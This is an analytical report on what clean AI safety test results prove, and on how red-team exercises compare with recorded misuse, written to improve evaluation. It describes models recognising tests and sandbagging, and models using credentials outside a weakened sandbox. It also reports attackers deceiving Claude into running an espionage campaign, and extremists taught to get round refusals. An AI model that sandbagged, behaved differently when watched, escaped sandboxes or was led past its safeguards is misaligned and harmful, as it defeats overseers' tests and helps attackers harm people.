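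Tests can't prove that a model will never help an attacker. A model that has refused a thousand requests may still help with the next one. But few judgements about safety rest on proof. If 10,000 patients take a drug and none dies, the drug might still be able to kill, but there is good reason to think that it rarely does. A test that finds no misuse of an AI system can provide the same sort of evidence, provided that harm would have been common enough to turn up and the testers would have recognised it.

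### Zero harms in 520 prompts

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a fraction p of harmful requests. It gets through one request without harm with probability 1 − p, so if the requests are independent, it gets through n of them with probability:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, mentioned in the previous section, has 520 requests. A model that helps with 1 in 100 such requests has a 0.5 percent chance of helping with none of them (0.99⁵²⁰), but a model that helps with 1 in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance (0.999⁵²⁰). An attacker who sent the second model 1,000 such requests would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

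To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set the chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal *JAMA*. With 520 prompts, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher, the test would have turned up at least one harmful reply more than 95 percent of the time. A company that reports only "no harmful outputs" could add this bound without running more tests.

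The bound is too low if the judge misses harmful replies. A judge that catches only half of them doubles it to about 1.1 percent. Related prompts raise it too. If the 520 prompts came from about 21 templates, with 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, they would be worth roughly 153 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2 percent. (Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly, since this shortcut is only approximate.)

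A failure to find a difference between two models is informative only if the test is large. According to Kaur, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is under 23 percent. A company using AdvBench could therefore halve or double its model's harm rate and truthfully report no significant change.

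### Four clean scenarios

The same formula applies to the choice of scenarios. If designers could draw four at random from all future attempts at misuse, they would miss a class that makes up 10 percent of attempts about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). They would need 29 scenarios to bring that chance below 5 percent. Even if every run revealed any help the model could give, four clean results would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a model that helps in up to 53 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.05^(1/4)).

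Designers choose their scenarios by hand, so they don't have even this weak guarantee. All four of RAND's attackers were organised groups, so repeating the same four vignettes would never have tested a lone attacker. A chosen set can be more informative than a random one if the designers pick the cases where the model is most likely to help. But they have to know which cases those are, and finding no misuse can't confirm that they were right.

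Kaur argues more generally that a clean result puts no limit on the rate of harm in real use unless the testers can show that the test resembles that use. A test may almost never include the situations in which a model is harmful, even if they make up most of real use.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the gap doesn't measure how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing test sets.

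### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper bound gives the rates that remain plausible. To decide on a release, a company also needs to know how much more confident it should be that the model is acceptable. Kaur answers this with the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

Here pᵤ is the harm rate of an unsafe model and pₛ that of an acceptable one, which Kaur usually sets at half of pᵤ. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the model is acceptable. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.07, so someone who considered the rates equally likely before the test should be 93 percent confident in the lower one afterwards. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should be only 56 percent confident.

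So the saying is wrong about harms that would be common in an unsafe model, and close to right about rare ones. Kaur also argues that finding no harmful replies can be stronger evidence than finding one. For 520 prompts, this happens once the unsafe model's rate of harmful replies is above about 0.13 percent. Above about 0.27 percent, even one harmful reply is fewer than an unsafe model would typically produce, so both results favour the acceptable model, and finding none favours it more.

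The evidential ceiling is Kaur's term for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. The most reassuring result from a prompt set is zero harms, so the ceiling for reassurance depends on the number of prompts and the harm rate. Relabelling or averaging the scores afterwards can't raise the ceiling, but using a judge that catches more harmful replies can, because harm is then detected at a higher rate.

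The number of prompts needed for a given shift is approximately:

n ≈ −ln τ / [pᵤ × (1 − r)]

Here τ is the likelihood ratio the testers want and r is pₛ/pᵤ, or one half in Kaur's examples. The exact figures are:

| What a clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
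| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row a company needs depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times worse, and the company starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it needs the last row.

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000, and can't divide them by 100 if it is below about 1 in 11,000. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger prompt sets and look for other evidence.

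These calculations use assumed harm rates, not measured ones. Kaur took them from a small number of published estimates and claims only that current evidence can't exclude the possibility that help with biological weapons falls below the boundary. The limit of 100,000 prompts is also debatable. A computer could easily send a million, but writing a million substantively different harmful requests and grading the replies reliably would be much harder. If "acceptable" means a model that never helps, the numbers in the table fall by about half. Changing these assumptions moves the boundary, but a prompt set of practical size still provides very little reassurance about harm that occurs once in a million requests.

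### Testers who would have found it

A harm rate depends on the testers as well as the model. A skilled red team may succeed where a fixed list of prompts almost always fails, and its failure is then much more informative. Kaur therefore rewrites the formula with q₁, the chance that a procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one:

likelihood ratio of one failure = (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

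| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Ratio after one failure | Ratio after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| Red team that beats nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Single prompt from a fixed list | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.9995 | 0.998 |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula. One failure by the first team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from the list. The two red teams have the same success rate against unsafe models, so if a company advertised only this rate, readers could not tell the teams apart.

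The second team is another exception to the saying. Its successes mean little, as the previous section explained, but a failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a third, so failure is the more informative result.

For a red team, each failure in the table is one whole failed campaign. The upper bound is 95 percent after one failed campaign and still 45 percent after five. Counting a campaign's 100 messages as separate trials would wrongly give a bound of about 3 percent. Without knowing q₁, readers can learn very little from a few experts' failed attempts.

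Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a system known to have the dangerous capability. If they can't elicit the capability from the control, the test is too weak and its result for the new model means nothing. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. A few runs aren't enough, since ten successes out of ten show only that q₁ is probably above 74 percent. Estimating q₀ is harder, because testers need a model that they know to be acceptable. If they know only that q₀ is at most 50 percent, and q₁ is 90 percent, they can still claim a ratio of 0.2 or lower for one failure to find misuse.

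Trials with human participants could use positive controls too. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could have included a third group with an experienced biologist on call. If that group had also finished no more often than the internet-only group, the AI group's result would not have been evidence that the models were unhelpful.

Tests of safeguards can use the same model with the safeguards off as a positive control. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of an OpenAI model, including one with no biological safeguards. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused all the requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, but an early version without the external filters rarely refused. This showed that the test could detect missing safeguards, and that one layer of safeguards was weak even though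 the full product had refused every request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

That last result is less reassuring than the same score would have been the first time, because OpenAI now knew what the test had found. Kaur warns that a model can learn to refuse one phrasing of a request without becoming less likely to help with what the person wants. To rule this out, testers need requests that the developer hasn't seen.

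### Weak tests and wary models

Testers may also find no misuse because they didn't know how to use the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5 percent of the time in a test of whether models could exploit a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers then gave it better tools and instructions, and it succeeded 71 percent of the time on the first attempt and 100 percent of the time when allowed several. A company that had relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated a model it had already released.

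The problem continues with newer models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 on one test of AI research.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. They make a partial exception for misuse, where testers only have to find what attackers could find. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to retrain the model for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, and testers may never match a well-resourced government. Testers also have much less time than attackers. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, whereas attackers can keep working on a released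 model for as long as it is available.

If a more capable model recognises that it is being tested, it might also refuse requests that it would otherwise help with, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model would help with 1 percent of harmful requests in real use, but spots 90 percent of test requests and refuses them all. It then helps with only 0.1 percent of test requests, and its chance of getting through 520 of them without helping once rises from 0.5 to 59 percent.

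A larger test would eventually catch this model, but it may not catch one that decides once, near the start, whether the whole exercise is a test. If there is a 30 percent chance that an unsafe model decides it is being tested and behaves well throughout, its chance of a clean result is at least 30 percent, however many prompts follow. The likelihood ratio of a clean result (unsafe to safe) therefore can't fall below 0.3, so a clean result can't divide the odds that the model is unsafe by more than about 3.3. A positive control won't reveal the problem if the control model is worse at recognising tests than the model being evaluated.

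Recent models show more signs of recognising tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's similar finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. These signs may understate how often models recognise tests, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

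It is hard to tell how much this distorts the results. Anthropic tested models on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out of a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21 percent of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The rate may have fallen because Mythos 5.2 was better behaved, more suspicious, or both. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, 3.3 percent, but voiced less suspicion, which suggests that a model can score low without being as suspicious. These tests concern misbehaviour by the model itself, but the same doubt applies when a model refuses to help an attacker.

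Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes OpenAI research on models that reason more about how they are being judged. These models followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. The type of test probably matters too, since a list of 520 blunt requests for harmful material looks much more like a test than a novice's question about why her cells have died.

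### What to report with a clean result

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each type of harm before using a clean result in a safety argument. The main ones answer six questions:

| Question | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| What harm did the testers look for? | The category and the threat model behind it |
| How many independent attempts did they make? | The number of prompts or campaigns, replies per prompt, and the correlation between related prompts |
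| How high could the rate still be? | The exact number of harmful results and a 95 percent upper bound |
| Would they have found the harm? | The success rate on a positive control, and an estimate for an acceptable model |
| How much evidence did the decision need? | The required likelihood ratio, with the prior odds and losses behind it |
| Does the result extend to other requests? | Results for reworded requests and unfamiliar attacks, and similarity to real use |

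Suppose a company finds no harm in 520 prompts but thinks an unsafe model would give harmful help only once in 10,000 prompts. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so the company can say little more than that the rate of harm on requests like these is probably below 1 in 174. Under the template, a company should say when a harm is too rare to detect with any practical number of prompts, and name the other evidence it relies on.

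Kaur claims that laboratories already hold all the data they need to fill in the template. This seems optimistic, since Kaur also describes q₀ as hard to estimate. But laboratories could publish the sample sizes, counts and bounds with no extra effort, and that alone would be a large improvement.

### When developers can't rule a capability out

Developers often use "rule-out" tests, which are easier than the dangerous task. If a model fails the test, it would probably fail the dangerous task too. Passing doesn't show that the model can do the dangerous task, but it means the test can no longer provide reassurance. More and more models now pass these tests.

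Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require its "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned help to what it called "moderately-resourced state programs". In a trial with experts, the model was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made errors that would have caused the protocols to fail.

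But Anthropic described this judgement as less clear than it would like, and warned that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". The company explained that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers were, which capabilities they needed, and how those capabilities translated into real risk, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. A larger prompt set would not have helped with this. In cyber security, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the puzzles in one standard set when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic said its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress.

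Later statements are more hedged. Anthropic said, with some stated uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 could give "limited" help to people otherwise unable to develop chemical or biological weapons. It treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, the lower of the company's two current levels, and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. Treating a model as having these capabilities lets the company add safeguards without first proving that the model is dangerous.

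At the higher level, the wording of the threshold now matters as much as the test results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers develop novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. It would have struggled to reach so clear a negative under the old wording. The change may be justified, since replacing a specialist is a more clear-cut achievement than helping one. However, readers who see only "below the threshold" in two successive reports could easily think that the models had stayed equally safe.

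An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic relied heavily on tests run by people when it decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the threshold dated from May 2026, several models earlier. Human-run tests may be better suited to a question about replacing experts, but they are slow and produce few independent trials.

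An unresolved question can quickly turn into a positive finding. Within weeks, OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra had Critical cyber capability to confirming it. It then classified GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber security and High, the level below, in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biology evaluations for the High and Critical levels. Since OpenAI already accepts that the model is High in biology, only the Critical evaluations can now provide reassurance there. The blogger thezvi doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but isn't confident that it doesn't.

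### Clean results in a larger argument

A company that assumes its model is dangerous has to show that its safeguards work, and it again relies largely on tests that find no weaknesses. These results are usually better evidence than a failure to find dangerous capabilities, because testers can switch the safeguards off and check that the test detects the difference.

The number of requests a safeguard blocks is a poor substitute for such a test. In early use, Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That is true only if the additional requests it let through were all harmless. To find out, testers have to send both models requests they already know to be harmful.

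Companies also combine clean results with other kinds of evidence. If the sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three clean results with ratios of 0.3 each have a combined ratio of 0.027, which divides the odds by about 37. But if the model recognised all three tests for the same reason, the combined ratio might still be close to 0.3. Combining methods is therefore most useful when they would fail for different reasons.

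According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI similarly argues that fixed tests, observation of real use, and audits in which AI agents search for faults are more convincing together than any one of them is alone. Fixed tests cover only known risks, while the agents can find new faults but can't show how often those faults occur in practice. Observing real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but for a public product most of it happens after the decision to release.

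A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026 and now asks whether several layers of protection are sufficient together, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a series of claims that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' wishes. One claim is that unknown severe misalignment of the most pervasive kind is very unlikely. A later claim is that, even if this is wrong, the resulting harm would be somewhat likely to be mitigated. The report lists as a limitation that models might recognise tests without anyone noticing. Its argument is about the models' own behaviour, but an argument about misuse could have the same structure, with a fallback for each test that might have wrongly found no misuse.

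Nobody has worked out how to combine such different kinds of evidence. Kaur suggests that a safety case should never claim more confidence than the combined ceilings of its evidence allow, but has calculated a ceiling only for tests and red-team campaigns, and isn't sure the idea would work in real safety cases.

Developers who publish a model's weights have fewer kinds of evidence to combine. Zhang points out that users can remove the safeguards and retrain the model, and that the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. These developers have to rely much more on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability even after retraining. If red-teaming missed a way to misuse the model, they can't add a safeguard later.

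## Whether exercises predict misuse in the world

Most red-team exercises end once a model has produced something harmful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises this practice because it doesn't show whether anyone could use the output. Real misuse also requires someone who wants to carry out an attack and can obtain materials, make the weapon or software work, get past defenders and avoid arrest. Companies nevertheless rely on exercises when they decide what to release, in effect treating them as forecasts. By late 2026, investigators had recorded enough real misuse to allow a rough comparison with exercise results.

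### From a transcript to an attack

In an October 2026 interview, Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would then have to obtain materials, design, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She said it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", so researchers rely on "snapshots" of where and how an attacker could use AI.

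A formula from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) helps to place these snapshots. For one type of attack:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

This is the village fair formula with the number of tries split into two factors. The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, as in the earlier five-step attack. Exercises provide good evidence about only a few of these factors.

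| Factor | What an exercise can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Almost nothing, because the organisers recruit the attackers | Who wants to attack, and whether AI attracts new people |
| Attempts per actor | How much time AI saves on each attempt | How often people would try, and whether the police would stop them |
| Planning and technical steps | A fair amount, from controlled trials and cyber ranges | Whether stand-ins perform like real attackers |
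| Obtaining materials, getting past defenders, avoiding detection | Little, unless the designers include suppliers and defenders | How real suppliers, security staff and police would react |
| Harm per success | In a cyber range, how much of the network the attacker controlled | How valuable the target was and how quickly it recovered |

Because the factors multiply, doubling the chance of getting through one step doubles the expected harm, however hard the other steps are. But the chance of getting through a step can't exceed 100 percent, so if attackers already get through the planning step 80 percent of the time, even a perfect adviser can raise expected harm by only a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25). An uplift trial is therefore most informative when it covers a step at which attackers usually fail. Doubling may also overestimate the increase in harm, since people who needed a chatbot to write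 their plan are probably worse than average at later steps.

Motive is the hardest factor to study this way, because the organisers give the red team its motive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorist groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and could lose this support by killing indiscriminately. Such a group might never carry out an attack, even if a chatbot gave it excellent plans.

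The cyber risk model distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to go after bigger and better-defended victims. Suppose AI makes a criminal gang's attacks 1.2 times as likely to succeed, triples their number and doubles the average loss. The expected harm rises by a factor of 1.2 × 3 × 2 = 7.2, but an exercise that measured only the success rate would find an improvement of 20 percent. (The factors also interact, since attacks on better-defended victims fail more often.)

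Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which a China-based app studio used Claude to run fake dating profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Most of the harm came from this scale, which a test of how convincingly Claude flirts would not have measured.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how researchers can put numbers into such a formula. They first estimate the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how much a piece of evidence, such as a benchmark score, should change each factor. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values, which produces a range for the total risk.

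That range will usually be wide. Suppose the experts know each of the four factors to within a factor of 3 in either direction, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 3^√4 = 9 in either direction. An exercise that removed all doubt about the chance of success would reduce this only to 3^√3, or about 6.7. Exercises enter the calculation only through the experts' opinion of what a score implies, so the simulation can't confirm that the score predicts anything.

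### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the evidence about misuse into three stages: plausibility (whether a system can do the harmful thing at all), performance (how well it does it), and observed use (whether people do it in practice). Somebody must first think of the misuse, a step the paper calls Stage 0, because people don't test for threats that nobody has thought of.

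Red-teaming belongs mainly to the plausibility stage, where one success is enough. Goldstein and Sastry would also have testers treat a misuse as plausible if a model almost completes the task and better prompting or some retraining could make it succeed. This leaves a safety margin for attackers who turn out to be better than the testers at using the model. The MIT classroom exercise provided this kind of evidence.

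At the performance stage, researchers measure quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and compare the system with whatever an attacker would otherwise use. RAND's planning study and the laboratory trials are tests of this kind. A few such tests take place in the real world. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which two political scientists, Kreps and Kriner, sent 7,132 American state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. No ethical version of this experiment exists for biological weapons. Even for propaganda, a fully realistic test would require giving the system to a real propaganda agency.

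Evidence of observed use comes from companies that monitor their users, journalists and other outside investigators, and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what the model was used for, who used it and how often. In their example, testers worry that terrorists will use a model to invent a new chemical weapon. The terrorists might instead use it to choose a time and place for an attack and to organise their communications, or the user might be a state with little knowledge of chemistry. One person who asks a dangerous question once is a much smaller problem than dozens of groups who ask it routinely.

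Analysts have mispredicted how a technology would be misused before. In the 1980s, American government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that one cause of such errors is mirroring, in which analysts assume that an adversary would act as they would. Red-teamers seem especially prone to this, since their job is to work out what they would do in the attacker's place.

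Observed use is the most direct evidence, but it is available only after release. A company deciding whether to release a model has such evidence only for earlier models and other companies' products. Goldstein and Sastry expect the stages to overlap in practice, with testers getting ideas for new scenarios from incidents.

### What investigators have recorded

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers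 and government agencies. The group persuaded Claude that it was a security firm carrying out defensive tests, and Claude then performed 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected the malware, the agents rewrote it until the product no longer did.

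The same report's section on conventional weapons describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers for its missile programmes. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Red-teamers would probably have recorded a success as soon as Claude wrote working software.

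The report's five biology cases all involve working scientists, who had got round Anthropic's ban on users in their regions:

- Someone sought help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, but the company investigated further, partly because a military research institute would host the work.
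- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was limited and mainly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
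- A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a program for improving them. The declared purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules act on targets that cause paralysis.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls. It does not claim that any of these people intended harm, or that the cases show Claude has made a biological attack imminent.

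The third body of evidence comes from outside the companies. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the results in detail. Both main factions had set up specialist AI units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Commanders sent questions to these units and received advice, while ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign trainers taught selected leaders in the faction aligned with Islamic State how to use chatbots and get round refusals.

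Former members said they had used AI to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, make explosives more powerful and review attacks afterwards. One said they had learned from it that sending 20 fighters sometimes made more sense than sending 200. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new compared with the internet. eNCA carried the AFP report as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

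Her study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The evidence for bigger explosions comes from former fighters' memories, and they may have credited the chatbot with improvements that came from practice or from the foreign trainers. The accounts of the units, the training and the subscriptions are more convincing, because people can report how their organisation worked without knowing what caused its results.

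According to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime*, a separate Cambridge study of underground cybercrime forums found that members rarely discussed whether AI tools were useful for crime, and that skilled programmers used coding assistants much as ordinary developers do. The researchers did not see the pattern Anthropic had described in August 2025, in which a criminal used its coding tool to extort 17 organisations. Both findings could be correct, since Anthropic publishes its most notable cases and the most skilled criminals have little reason to discuss their methods on a forum.

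### What the scenarios had anticipated

Exercises predicted fairly well what models would be able to do, but were worse at predicting who would use them and for what. Their record is best on hacking. Before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, its evaluations had shown models' cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and it had predicted that they would continue to develop. The company was struck afterwards by how quickly this had happened at scale. The AI Security Institute's results on its simulated company network came seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign, so they can't count as a forecast.

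The institute's ranges also had no active defenders, so they did not test how well an attacker can use AI agents to keep rewriting malware until security products miss it. Adding working detection software to a range would let testers measure how long an attacker stays hidden as well as how many steps it completes.

In biology, the MIT class, Hong and colleagues' trial and RAND's study all focused on amateurs or on groups such as terrorists and cults. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases resemble neither. But some testers, including OpenAI in its 2024 trial, had considered experts, and Anthropic's former CBRN-4 threshold referred to state programmes.

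The tasks were even harder to foresee than the users. Writing a grant application, tidying up data and drafting a progress report would have seemed too dull for a vignette. But this sort of work takes up much of a scientist's time, and a model that does it in an hour could speed up a weapons programme without revealing any dangerous facts. The usual tests of dangerous knowledge would not detect that help. Requests for it would also be hard to treat as a warning sign, because legitimate laboratories want the same help.

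RAND's design was close to how Boko Haram organised its use of AI. RAND wanted each red cell to include somebody who knew language models, and the Boko Haram factions gave that job to whole units. One of RAND's vignettes also involved a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region. But RAND's teams planned a biological attack, while the factions' use of AI remained conventional. Some former members did tell Juelich they were open to weapons that cause mass casualties.

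RAND's most favourable result for chatbots was on operations, though it could easily have been due to chance. But former Boko Haram members described a lot of help with tactics and organisation, so it would be worth testing operations again with a larger sample.

Analysts who relied on precedent also missed part of this. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expected propaganda and recruitment to be among terrorists' most important uses of AI, and the overall change to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich also found AI used in attack planning, weapons repair and training, though her findings could still be called cumulative. The closest published description may be Goldstein and Sastry's example of imaginary terrorists who used a chatbot for logistics instead of chemistry, but they meant it to illustrate how forecasts go wrong, not as a prediction.

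All these comparisons benefit from hindsight. A reader can usually find one vignette among the dozens published that resembles the latest incident, and nobody has counted the vignettes that don't yet resemble any incident. A scenario that hasn't happened may still have been a good one if the exercise led a company to add a safeguard that prevented it.

### What the records miss

The recorded cases are a poor sample of misuse because a company can monitor only its own users. In the chikungunya case, the reseller's platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic couldn't see part of what happened. Open-weight models leave a larger gap, because people can run them on their own computers. Guerra's team at RAND found that several such models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was inexpensive and easy.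 Attackers who choose these models for secrecy will rarely appear in any company's report.

Even on their own platforms, companies find only some of the misuse, and what they find depends on where they look. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and 50 scientists at state institutes make worrying requests. If investigators notice 1 percent of the amateurs and 20 percent of the scientists, they will have 10 cases of each. The two groups would look equally common in the record, although there are 20 times as many amateurs.

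Anthropic's five biology cases probably underrepresent lone amateurs. The company says that its filters would likely block openly malicious requests, and that it chose to report subtler interactions, which look harmless until someone examines the context. The lack of lone amateurs among the cases is therefore very weak evidence that amateurs aren't trying. The cases do establish that testers should include institutional scientists among their imagined attackers.

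More data won't necessarily reduce the bias. Goldstein and Sastry cite research on cyberattack databases that found adding cases can make the bias worse if the hidden attacks differ from the public ones. In the example above, doubling the effort spent on state institutes would produce more cases but make the total more misleading.

Reports of real-world misuse, like reports of red-team successes, rarely include a denominator. Anthropic gives one for a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That count is much more useful than another alarming case, but it covers only one kind of user, and Anthropic doesn't give an exact number for the worrying efforts.

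Intent is often impossible to establish. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, described the biology cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic itself claims much less. The same experiments could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists may not know which their government wants. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Recording all five cases in a database as "attempted bioweapons development" would go beyond the evidence, but leaving them out might omit the most serious misuse so far.

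Anthropic also has its own interests. It uses these cases to argue that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic chose the cases or what the scientists wrote. Juelich's interviews don't depend on a company's cooperation, but people who have left a movement may differ from those who stayed, and 27 of them can't represent every terrorist group. DW reports that staff at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, have seen other extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. That makes it less likely that Boko Haram is unique, but it doesn't show that other groups are as well organised.

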